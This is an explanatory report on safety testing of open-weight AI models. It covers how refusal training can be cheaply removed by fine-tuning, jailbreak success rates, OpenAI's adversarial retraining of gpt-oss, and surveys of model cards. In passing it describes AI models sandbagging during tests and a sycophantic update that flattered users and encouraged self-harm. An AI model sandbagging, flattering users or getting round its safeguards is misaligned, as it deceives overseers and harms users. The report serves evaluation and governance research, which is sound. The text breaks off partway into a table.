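# Published safety evaluations and red-teaming for open-weight AI models, and what their absence means for governance

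## What are open-weight models, and what counts as a published safety evaluation?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.AI's GLM and DeepSeek's models, and OpenAI has published two under the name gpt-oss. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers under its developer's control, and users reach it only through an interface that the developer can monitor, change or withdraw. A safety evaluation is a structured test of a model's dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies or safeguards. Developers of the strongest closed models usually publish such tests with a major release, but developers of open-weight models often do not, even though they cannot recall a model after releasing it.

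### Weights, downloads and hosted services

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers it acquires in training. A language model breaks its input into short pieces of text, then uses many layers of arithmetic with fixed weights to calculate a probability for each possible next piece. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples until those probabilities become useful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are a set of files that cost almost nothing to copy, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

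The hardware needed to run an open-weight model varies by model. Most of the models that Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined in *The Use of Open Models in Research* had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and a single graphics processor or a small cluster can probably run them. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power and some engineering skill to run.

When someone uses a developer's hosted service, the model runs on the developer's servers. The developer keeps the weights and can filter, log and limit use. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those controls. A third company can also host an open-weight model and sell access to it. That company can filter and monitor its own customers, but customers who object can switch to another host or download the weights.

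### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

People often call these releases "open source", which overstates what they include. The Open Source Initiative reserves the term for releases with the weights, the code that prepares the data and runs the training, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer assembled that data (*Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, 2026). Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, qualifies. Researchers inserted new information into its training data and watched what the model memorised and forgot, which they could not have done with the weights alone. Few prominent models meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the required account of the training data.

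Llama's licence also restricts what users may do, whereas open-source licences generally impose very few restrictions. But a licence is hard to enforce against someone who already has the files. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Llama models despite an explicit prohibition, and concludes that technical access to the weights is the more pressing concern for governance. For safety purposes, then, the main distinction is whether the weights are available. Open-source models raise all the control problems that open-weight models do, though their data and code make them easier to examine.

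### What open weights are good for

The case for publishing weights is strong, and researchers who work on the risks largely accept it. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there. A model small enough for a phone works without a connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal. Users can also fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) for minority languages or specialised tasks, such as legal drafting, that a large company may have no commercial reason to serve.

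Cost is another attraction. Users who run a model locally pay for hardware and electricity, and those who prefer a hosted version can choose among competing providers. In Mozilla's August 2026 comparison of list prices, an open model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a composite capability index, at 30% of the price. This competition also spreads control of the technology beyond a few firms and countries.

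The best-supported benefit of open weights is to research. Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open models and found 258 that could not have been done in the same way without the weights. They sorted what researchers do with models into eight uses, five of which, including compressing a model and combining it with another, are possible only with the weights. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internals mostly require the weights, since closed services offer limited versions at best. Only prompting, which means sending inputs and studying the outputs, works equally well on open and closed models, and it was nearly all that researchers did in 137 papers that used closed models. We cannot tell from this sample how much of the work researchers would have done another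 way without the weights.

Some of that research concerns safety. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, outsiders could study a model close to the frontier without asking the company for permission. Releasing weights therefore lets more people evaluate a model, but they can start only after the release.

### What a developer gives up

Publishing a model's weights also removes the usual way of correcting a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, which had more than 3 million downloads a month and could not be withdrawn in the same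 way. Hugging Face, the main repository for downloadable models, can delete a model from its site, which will stop many casual users from getting it, but copies that people have stored or uploaded elsewhere will remain. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back.

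The weights also do not include all the safeguards of a hosted service. Much of the protection in a commercial chatbot is outside the model, in filters that scan requests and answers and in systems that suspend abusive accounts. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can leave it out, a step that Casper and colleagues call trivial. The weights do include whatever the developer trained into the model, chiefly its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Further training can remove that too, so an evaluation of a downloadable model has to consider modified versions.

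Finally, the developer cannot see who uses the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer can do none of these for a downloaded copy. It cannot trace an incident to an account, and although it can publish a corrected version, nobody has to install it. The difference from closed models is one of degree, because a company that sells access through an API sees little of what its customers build, though it can still cut them off.

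Testing before release is one of several protections for a closed model, and the developer can recover from mistakes in it, but for an open-weight model it is the last point at which the developer's findings can change what the public receives. Bengio and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should not release open weights without evaluating the risks, using both established methods and additional tests for models that others may modify. This becomes more urgent as open-weight models improve. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the strongest open-weight models have trailed the strongest closed ones by only about four months on average.

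### The kinds of safety evidence

Capability tests measure what a model can do. In an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers publish these fixes before the update reaches users. The model produced attacks for six releases of the browser, each needing only one click from the victim. This result doesn't show whether the model would refuse the same task from a self-declared criminal.

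Tests of tendencies measure how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to misbehave. One such tendency is sycophancy, the fault in the GPT-4o update. A tester can ask a model factual questions with and without a mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the opinion shifts the answer towards the mistake. Another tendency is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during a test, making the capability results too low.

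Refusal tests are simpler. The tester sends a fixed list of harmful requests and counts the refusals. A jailbreak test sends similar requests inside prompts designed to get around the model's training, for instance by presenting them as fiction. The results depend heavily on the number of attempts. According to the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model whose safeguards failed once in fifteen attempts would produce that figure, yet a test with one attempt per request would record a 93% refusal rate. This calculation is only a guide, because real attackers learn from each failure.

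In red-teaming, testers search for a model's weaknesses by any means they can think of, as an attacker would, rather than working through a fixed list of tests. A chemist, for example, might spend days breaking one forbidden question into smaller questions that each look harmless. Red-teaming produces a set of faults but no failure rate, and the results depend heavily on the testers' skill and the time they had. With open weights, testers can use the same tools as an adversary, so red-teaming can be more realistic than it is through a closed interface.

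A misuse assessment draws on such tests to judge how much a model would help someone who wants to cause harm. The most direct evidence is an uplift study, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model and a comparison group attempts it with, for example, only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is the model's contribution. A related idea, marginal risk, is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Published assessments have reached different conclusions. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss did not reach the company's high-capability thresholds even after being retrained to be harmful, while several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

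Most of these methods were developed with closed models in mind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, argues that existing practice does not account for the distinct risks of open weights.

### Where the results appear, and what to take for a result

Developers publish safety results in a few kinds of document. A model card briefly describes a model's purpose, training data and performance, usually on its download page. A technical report is a longer paper on how the developer built the model. Capability scores normally appear in both, and any refusal and jailbreak results appear in a safety section of either. A system card is a longer document about testing and safeguards, and is more common for closed models. Tests of a model's tendencies, misuse assessments and accounts of red-teaming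 normally appear there, though red-teaming tends to be only summarized because the details would help attackers. Developers occasionally publish an assessment as a separate paper, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Outside testers publish their results in papers or on their own websites.

Developers may also publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what results would stop a release. A framework is a promise about testing and contains no findings about any particular model. Meta had one when it released its most advanced open-weight series in 2025, but Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of those models against it, and the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

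Benchmark scores cause more confusion because nearly every release includes them. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and most benchmarks measure general skill in subjects such as mathematics or programming. A high programming score may hint that a model can write malicious software, but it does not measure that ability or show whether the model refuses harmful requests. A benchmark of questions about dangerous pathogens, by contrast, is a capability test in the sense used here, though Bengio and colleagues caution that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk.

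The lack of a published evaluation is weak evidence that a developer ran no tests, because it may have kept the results private. Casper and colleagues, who searched the model cards and technical reports of popular open-weight models for safety measures, warned that "no mention" does not imply "not implemented". But an unpublished test is of little help to anyone deciding whether to use, host or regulate a model, because they can't check its method or outcome. Claims about missing evaluations therefore refer only to the public record.

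Some developers publish a companion filter, a second model that screens the inputs and outputs of the first. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. Casper and colleagues regard these filters as meaningful contributions to safety but left them out of their review, which covered only safeguards that a user cannot trivially disable. Özcan and colleagues observed that by mid-2025 the French developer Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs without further capability testing. A filter is a safeguard, and only an evaluation can show how much harmful material it catches and what the model can do when a user leaves it off.

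## What does an evaluation of a downloadable model have to test?

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filters around it and train away its refusals, so an evaluation has to cover versions that users could create after release.

### What a refusal score leaves out

Refusals are easy to remove. According to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, a few dozen training examples can undo even the techniques meant to make a model resist tampering, and can do so in minutes. Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to train one themselves, because they can download one as easily as the original. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that their makers had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

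Refusals also conceal what a model can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, which included open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version refused and scored zero. A version that OpenAI had retrained to comply, and to do well at biology, scored above the company's expert baseline of roughly 20%. The zero accurately described how the released model behaves but didn't show what someone could get out of its weights.

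Outside testers face the same obstacle. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cybersecurity benchmark. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Not knowing what a model can do without its refusals matters less when the model is closed, because the developer can keep the refusals in place. That capability may be the most important thing to measure in an open-weight model, and testers need a way to measure it.

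Refusal scores are still useful because many people run a downloaded model unmodified, and a model that refuses will not help someone who asks for something dangerous on impulse. Wallace and colleagues call such tests a useful signal, but say their key flaw is that they cover only the version the developer released. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removing them onerous. An evaluator therefore has to test what a user can get from the weights and how much work that takes.

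### The most harmful version within a budget

We can write this as a maximum:

W(B) = max h(m(w)), taken over every modification m with cost(m) ≤ B

Here w stands for the released weights and m for any modification a user might make, including further training, merging the model with another, compressing it, and connecting it to tools such as a web browser. The resulting system is m(w). The function h scores that system's harmful capability in one domain, such as biology. B is the user's budget of money, data and skill, and a modification counts only if it requires no more of each than the user has. W(B) is the score of the most harmful version that a user with that budget could make.

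The maximum matters because a person who wants to cause harm will look for the version that works best, while an average over all modified versions would mostly reflect harmless ones. Leaving the model unchanged counts as a modification that uses none of the budget, so W(B) can never be lower than the released model's score. W(B) also can't fall as the budget grows.

The score h is harder to define than it looks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes each actor as standing on a partly built ladder, to which a model adds some rungs. An evaluation should measure how much closer the model brings that actor to causing harm. A high score for troubleshooting laboratory work means a lot if the actor was stuck on troubleshooting, but very little if the actor could not obtain the materials anyway.

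Money has the widest range of the three parts of the budget. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites studies in which researchers removed safety training for a few hundred dollars, while OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend millions on computing time. Data means examples of the task the attacker wants the model to learn, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether obtaining them is much of an obstacle. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor by skill: ordinary users who rely on bypass tools made by others, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams who can retrain the whole model, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer.

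Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run directly. So what an ordinary user can do may depend on the budget of the most capable person willing to share. A developer who tests only what a novice could do alone will miss what novices can do with a model someone else has modified.

A result such as "the modified model was not dangerous" means little until we know who was assumed to have modified it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang objects that developers often leave these assumptions implicit. The remedy is to write them down before testing, as medical researchers register a trial's analysis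 in advance. Otherwise a developer could choose the attacker's assumed budget after seeing the scores.

Nobody can calculate W(B) exactly, because no tester can try every modification. Tse and colleagues describe ordinary tests as giving a lower bound on worst-case behaviour and tampering tests as giving a tighter upper bound. Strictly, tampering tests also give a lower bound, since a modified version that scores 40 shows only that the maximum is at least 40. The result becomes a reasonable upper estimate if the tester had more money, better data and more skill than the attacker. Developers are well placed to run such tests, since few people know a model better than those who trained it.

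The maximum is also the wrong measure for accidents. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records, for example, may make it refuse less often. To measure that risk, a tester would make the changes that honest users typically make and check whether the safeguards weakened. A thorough evaluation would report this result along with the maximum.

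### Evaluations that fit open weights

Paskov and colleagues at RAND set four criteria for what they call proportional evaluation, and only one of the 37 model families they reviewed met all four. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites their paper, among others, to support its claims that developers seldom test for worst-case harm from malicious fine-tuning and that it remains unclear how to estimate that harm rigorously.

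Tse and colleagues set out more detailed requirements in a framework separate from RAND's criteria. They want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states, because attackers will have it too. They also want testers to try the whole range of modifications, since a safeguard that survives further training may fail when someone compresses the model or merges it with another. And they ask developers to test again whenever the training data, the model's tools or the form of release changes. A developer who tests a hosted model and then decides to publish the weights has changed the form of release, even if every parameter is the same.

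Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should be considered too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them. This lower threshold makes most sense when only the released version has been tested. A developer who has tested modified versions has already accounted for part of the difference, so lowering the threshold by the full amount would count that part twice. Some margin is still sensible because the estimate is uncertain and the release is permanent.

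To find out what a release adds to the world, the tester has to measure the maximum score of both the new model and the strongest model that people can already download, using the same budget, and subtract. If both reach 45, publishing the new one may change little. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations lack a systematic comparison of this kind. They also warn, as do Wallace and colleagues, that small increases can add up. Ten releases that each add two points to the best available score raise it by twenty in total, though each might have passed a test of marginal risk.

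### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study is the best worked example of such a test. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. OpenAI explains in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment should include a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

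The company asked whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to the "High" level in its safety framework, and whether releasing the model would advance open models' capabilities in biology. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues focused on biology and cybersecurity. They left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because the model was not close to High there and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

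OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build a model of its quality from scratch. To simulate the attacker, OpenAI used its best reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. One kind of training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without reducing general ability. Another aimed for the highest possible scores in each domain. For biology, the team combined specialist question sets with practice in using a web browser and in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which the model was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking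 into a deliberately vulnerable program.

The comparison models were the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed o3. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted model. For cybersecurity, it used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

| Test | What the retrained gpt-oss-120b achieved |
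|---|---|
| Questions on creating biological threats | From zero to above the expert baseline of about 20% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point above o3 |
| Debugging laboratory protocols | Below the expert baseline, even after training for it |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar to o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Slightly above the original model, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
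| Simulated computer networks | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

The results differed between the two domains because most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, which offered little in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as poor time management. OpenAI also estimated that a 75% success rate on the professional challenges would take about 367 attempts per problem. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

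OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either domain. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing it might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. On most of the biology tests, some existing open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

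This was a serious and expensive attempt, but whether it supports the conclusion depends largely on o3. OpenAI argued that the retrained model was below High because it was generally weaker than o3, which was itself below High. But o3 was not far below. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models and reviewed the method for OpenAI, noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The argument therefore relied heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in protocols. METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally, but did not say what they were or how it had arrived at them. So outsiders can check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model was to the High threshold.

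METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, plus one it considered partly addressed. The review was limited because OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and nobody asked METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

### What the study did not test

The largest omission concerns attackers with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case, even though the start-up would not need to intend any harm and anyone who downloaded the new weights would benefit from its large budget.

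OpenAI also put nearly all its effort into one kind of modification. Wallace and colleagues briefly tried other forms of training and sampling for cybersecurity, none of which added more than four percentage points. They did not continue the model's pretraining on biology texts, including the material that OpenAI had filtered out. They suspected that this would bring no quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model whose training data had not been filtered in the same way. They did not test this inference, and they list the possibility that such training would help among the study's limitations.

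The tools were simple too. The model worked alone with a browser or a terminal, although other researchers had already improved results by dividing work among several agents. The cybersecurity training contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter. They did not run an uplift study with human novices, so the results measure how well the model answers questions, not how much further a person would get with its help.

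OpenAI's comparison probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added beyond existing open models. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as a malicious user might, but did not do the same to the rival models because it lacked the capacity to do so for each of them.

Finally, the results reflect the tools and training methods available in August 2025. A model's weights stay the same after release, but these tools and methods improve. Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for abilities that default tests miss but simple modifications can bring out. In the notation above, W(B) can rise over the years even though w stays fixed, because the same B achieves more. A developer has to allow for this before release, since it can't reverse the decision afterwards.

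### Why the results are hard to compare

Even if every developer did what OpenAI did, we would have trouble comparing the results, because there is no standard test. Casper and colleagues credit two recent toolkits with making a start. One of them, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), measures the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. This gap widens as models get larger, so refusal scores become less informative for the models that matter most. But no toolkit covers the full range of modifications, and researchers disagree on the unit of measurement. Some count training steps, and others count the amount of text, the computing power or the effort an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests, developers may adopt superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose.

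Results can also depend on the speed and length of the extra training and the examples in it, and a safeguard that withstands one attack may fail against another. Researchers who propose new defences often report that their defences survive hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold out for only several hundred steps. Examples and steps are different units, but the pattern suggests that people are not good at breaking their own work, which is a strong reason to have someone other than the developer run the test. Even the larger figures may not mean much in practice, since thousands of steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

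A tester could try more settings, but the cost rises quickly. Five settings with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If one training run cost $500, testing them all would cost over half a million dollars, for a single kind of modification in a single domain. Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet has a general understanding of which attacks a tester must include and which are redundant. Progress on that question would help smaller developers more than any toolkit, because they cannot afford to test every combination.

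Public repositories hold millions of models, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that a large share derive from a comparatively small number of original releases. An evaluation applies only to the files that the tester examined. A model that passed may have descendants that would fail, and nothing ensures that anyone tests them before people use them. Testing every model under tampering is not currently feasible, and sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to identify models that break their content rules. This is another reason to estimate the worst case at the start. If the tester has covered the modifications that people later make, the original result also provides some evidence about the descendants.

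### One model, tested twice

Suppose a developer has a new language model that is good at biology. Before testing, the developer decides that a score of 50 out of 100 on a laboratory troubleshooting test would mean the model gives novices too much help. The test has a margin of error of four points. The developer also sends the model 100 plainly harmful requests and counts how many it refuses.

| Version tested | Attacker's cost | Requests refused | Troubleshooting score |
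|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | None | 98 | 5 |
| Weights as released | None | 90 | 11 |
| Refusals removed | $300 | 1 | 38 |
| Retrained by a professional team | $50,000 | 0 | 47 |
| Retrained by a well-resourced actor | $2 million | 0 | 54 |

If the developer plans only a hosted service, the first row is the main evidence. The service refuses nearly all harmful requests, the score is far below 50, and the developer can watch for abuse and correct mistakes. The developer has good reason to launch if it also tests for jailbreaks.

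Now suppose the developer wants to publish the weights. The professional team's 47 is too close to the limit of 50 to count as a pass, and the well-resourced actor exceeds that limit. The last row matters even though few people have $2 million to spend, because only one of them has to share the result for others to use it.

The developer then retrains the best existing open model in the same way. That model scores 41 with $50,000 and 45 with $2 million, so the new release would add six points at the smaller budget and nine at the larger. Comparing against the older model's untuned score of 33 would have inflated the smaller-budget difference to fourteen points. At the larger budget, the new release would raise the best open-model score past the threshold.

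So the imagined developer launches the hosted service and holds back the weights. Tse and colleagues would allow a staged release in such a case, and they cite GLM-5.3 as a precedent. Z.AI first gave access to vetted security partners, then offered the model more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But a delay does not make the weights any safer, so the developer decides to retrain the model without the most hazardous biology texts. Tse and colleagues regard this filtering as one of the most durable defences available. It may not work, since OpenAI's attempt to reduce the biology data in gpt-oss had no clear effect.

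If the retrained model still reached 52 with $2 million, the company would keep the weights on its servers. Suppose instead that it reached 36 with $50,000 and 42 with $2 million. Both scores would be below the threshold by more than the margin of error, and below what the older model already reaches on the same budgets. The developer could then publish the weights, along with the scores and the budgets it assumed.

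## How many open-weight releases come with published safety evaluations?

Hardly any open-weight releases come with published tests of what the model can do after someone modifies it. The number that come with ordinary safety tests, such as refusal scores, is less clear because the systematic counts measure other things. Some researchers looked for tests designed for open weights, while others searched model cards for words about safety, and their results range from 3% to 75%.

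### Tests designed for open weights

Paskov and colleagues at RAND reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. A family is a group of related models, such as the different sizes of Qwen3. Only one family (3%) met all four of their criteria, and most met none. The family that met all four may be gpt-oss, since OpenAI tested retrained versions of it, but that is only an inference.

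Casper and colleagues used a smaller sample to study what developers had written about particular safeguards. On 15 October 2025 they identified the ten most downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model) that year, and took the most downloaded model from each: Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4, EXAONE-Deep, Llada-8B and GLM-4.5. They added six image and video generators, most of which other researchers had identified as common tools for making deepfakes. They read each model's technical report or model card and recorded whether each safeguard received no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a section or paper of its own.

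| Safeguard | Language models that mention it (of 10) | Image and video models that mention it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering evaluation | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Means of tracing copies and modified versions | 0 | 0 |

For the language models, 43 of the 50 entries are "no mention", including every entry for DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, Llada-8B and GLM-4.5. The only tampering evaluation is OpenAI's for gpt-oss.

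The developers of the six language models discussed training data at different lengths. Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote a paragraph each, and IBM wrote a dedicated section. Some of the paragraphs describe safety training late in development rather than the more durable step of removing hazardous material before the main training begins. The count of six therefore probably overstates how many developers reported a lasting safeguard.

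Among the image and video models, FLUX and Wan2.x have a few sentences on training data, and the other four have nothing. These gaps exist even though, according to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The table covers only safeguards specific to open weights, which excludes ordinary refusal training and tests that rely on prompts alone. A developer with "no mention" in every row may still have done safety testing, and may even have published extensive jailbreak results. Only one of the five rows concerns an evaluation, and the researchers did not judge the quality of what they found. They suggest that "no mention" could mean developers don't use these techniques, use them without saying so, or are waiting for methods that work.

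Choosing models by downloads also favours small ones, because more people can run them. A blank for Llada-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, is less worrying than a blank for the much larger DeepSeek-R1, but each counts as one model in ten. Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 had five blanks, has since changed its approach a little by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages.

### What popular model cards contain

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger sample, the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, 376 (75%) had safety-specific fields, and 106 had an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for users and contains no test results.

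That 75% is far higher than RAND's 3%, but it is a very generous figure. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords in twelve categories of risk, which they took from guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The most common categories were information security, which appeared in 288 cards, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which appeared in 256. Both keyword lists include forms of the word "capabilities", so a card that mentions a model's "reasoning capabilities" counts towards both categories even if it never mentions hacking or weapons. Harmful bias came third, with 183 cards, but "bias" is also the name of an ordinary component of a neural network.

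The search is more reliable when it finds nothing than when it finds a match, because keywords this broad would seldom miss a card that reported a safety test. The cards for the remaining 124 models, a quarter of the most popular ones, therefore very probably contain no safety results. Some of their developers may have put results in a technical report, which the search did not cover.

Model cards that cover safety often include little that a user could act on. Chae and colleagues found many general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, with no description of how anyone had tested the model, how it had failed or under what conditions. A hospital choosing between two models could not use such a warning to tell which was safer, since it would be true of both.

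Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety-related keywords in its card. They tried several forms of regression, and in each the R² was below 0.01, meaning that downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts. DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss models all had many downloads, but their cards ranged from sparse to detailed.

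This is good evidence that demand alone does not produce documentation among popular models. Every model in the sample was among the top 500, so the result may not hold for the millions of less popular ones. The keyword count is also a crude measure of documentation, because longer cards tend to contain more keywords whatever their quality.

The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google had many safety keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. When the researchers plotted the cards by similarity of wording, several developers' cards formed distinct groups. Some of this is unsurprising, because a company tends to reuse one template for all its models, and the sample contained 96 Qwen models. So a single decision at one company can change what users learn about dozens of models. Alibaba, for instance, has a usage policy for Qwen that the cards do not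 mention.

### How open and closed developers compare

These reviews cover only open-weight models, so they cannot show whether closed developers do better. Two scorecards include both kinds of developer, but they rate companies rather than individual releases.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, using one flagship model per company. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% before discussing the rest. The average score was about 41 points, down from 58 the year before, partly because the test was harder. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same.

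According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the Stanford centre that helps run the project, the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average in every domain. The published figures imply overall averages of about 50 for the open group and 35 for the closed group, but IBM, with 95, and AI21 Labs, with 66, account for the whole difference. The other three open-weight developers are Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models far more people use. They averaged only 30, with DeepSeek scoring 32 and Alibaba 26.

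The closed developers varied just as widely. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second overall, while xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14 points each. Mistral, which publishes some models openly but was scored on its closed Medium 3, was also in the bottom group. Mistral and Midjourney earned none of the 34 points available for disclosing how they built their models.

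These totals are a poor measure of safety testing, however, because only five of the 100 questions are about evaluating risks. These cover whether the developer named the risks it considered, published test results when it released the model, supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and identified the outsiders who tested the model before release or under contract. Most of the other questions are about topics such as training data, energy use and customers. Open-weight developers also gain a point for publishing the weights, and they can't easily hide a model's basic design. Google, OpenAI and Amazon disclosed nothing about the basic design of their models.

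Closed developers may do better on the questions about safety, though the evidence is indirect. Wan and colleagues found that the seven companies in the middle of the ranking scored similarly in the model domain, which includes the questions on risk. Three of the seven are open-weight developers, which earn the points for weights and design. The closed companies must have made up the difference elsewhere in that domain, possibly on risk evaluations and safeguards. Wan and colleagues also report that most of the companies in the full ranking publish some evaluation of risks but give too little detail for others to repeat it.

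The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, deals more directly with testing. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven outside experts to grade them. The Risk Assessment grade covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard testers tried to bring out those capabilities, human uplift trials, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws. The Current Harms grade covers scores on outside safety benchmarks, privacy, known incidents, and military use.

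| Company | Flagship model in 2025 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
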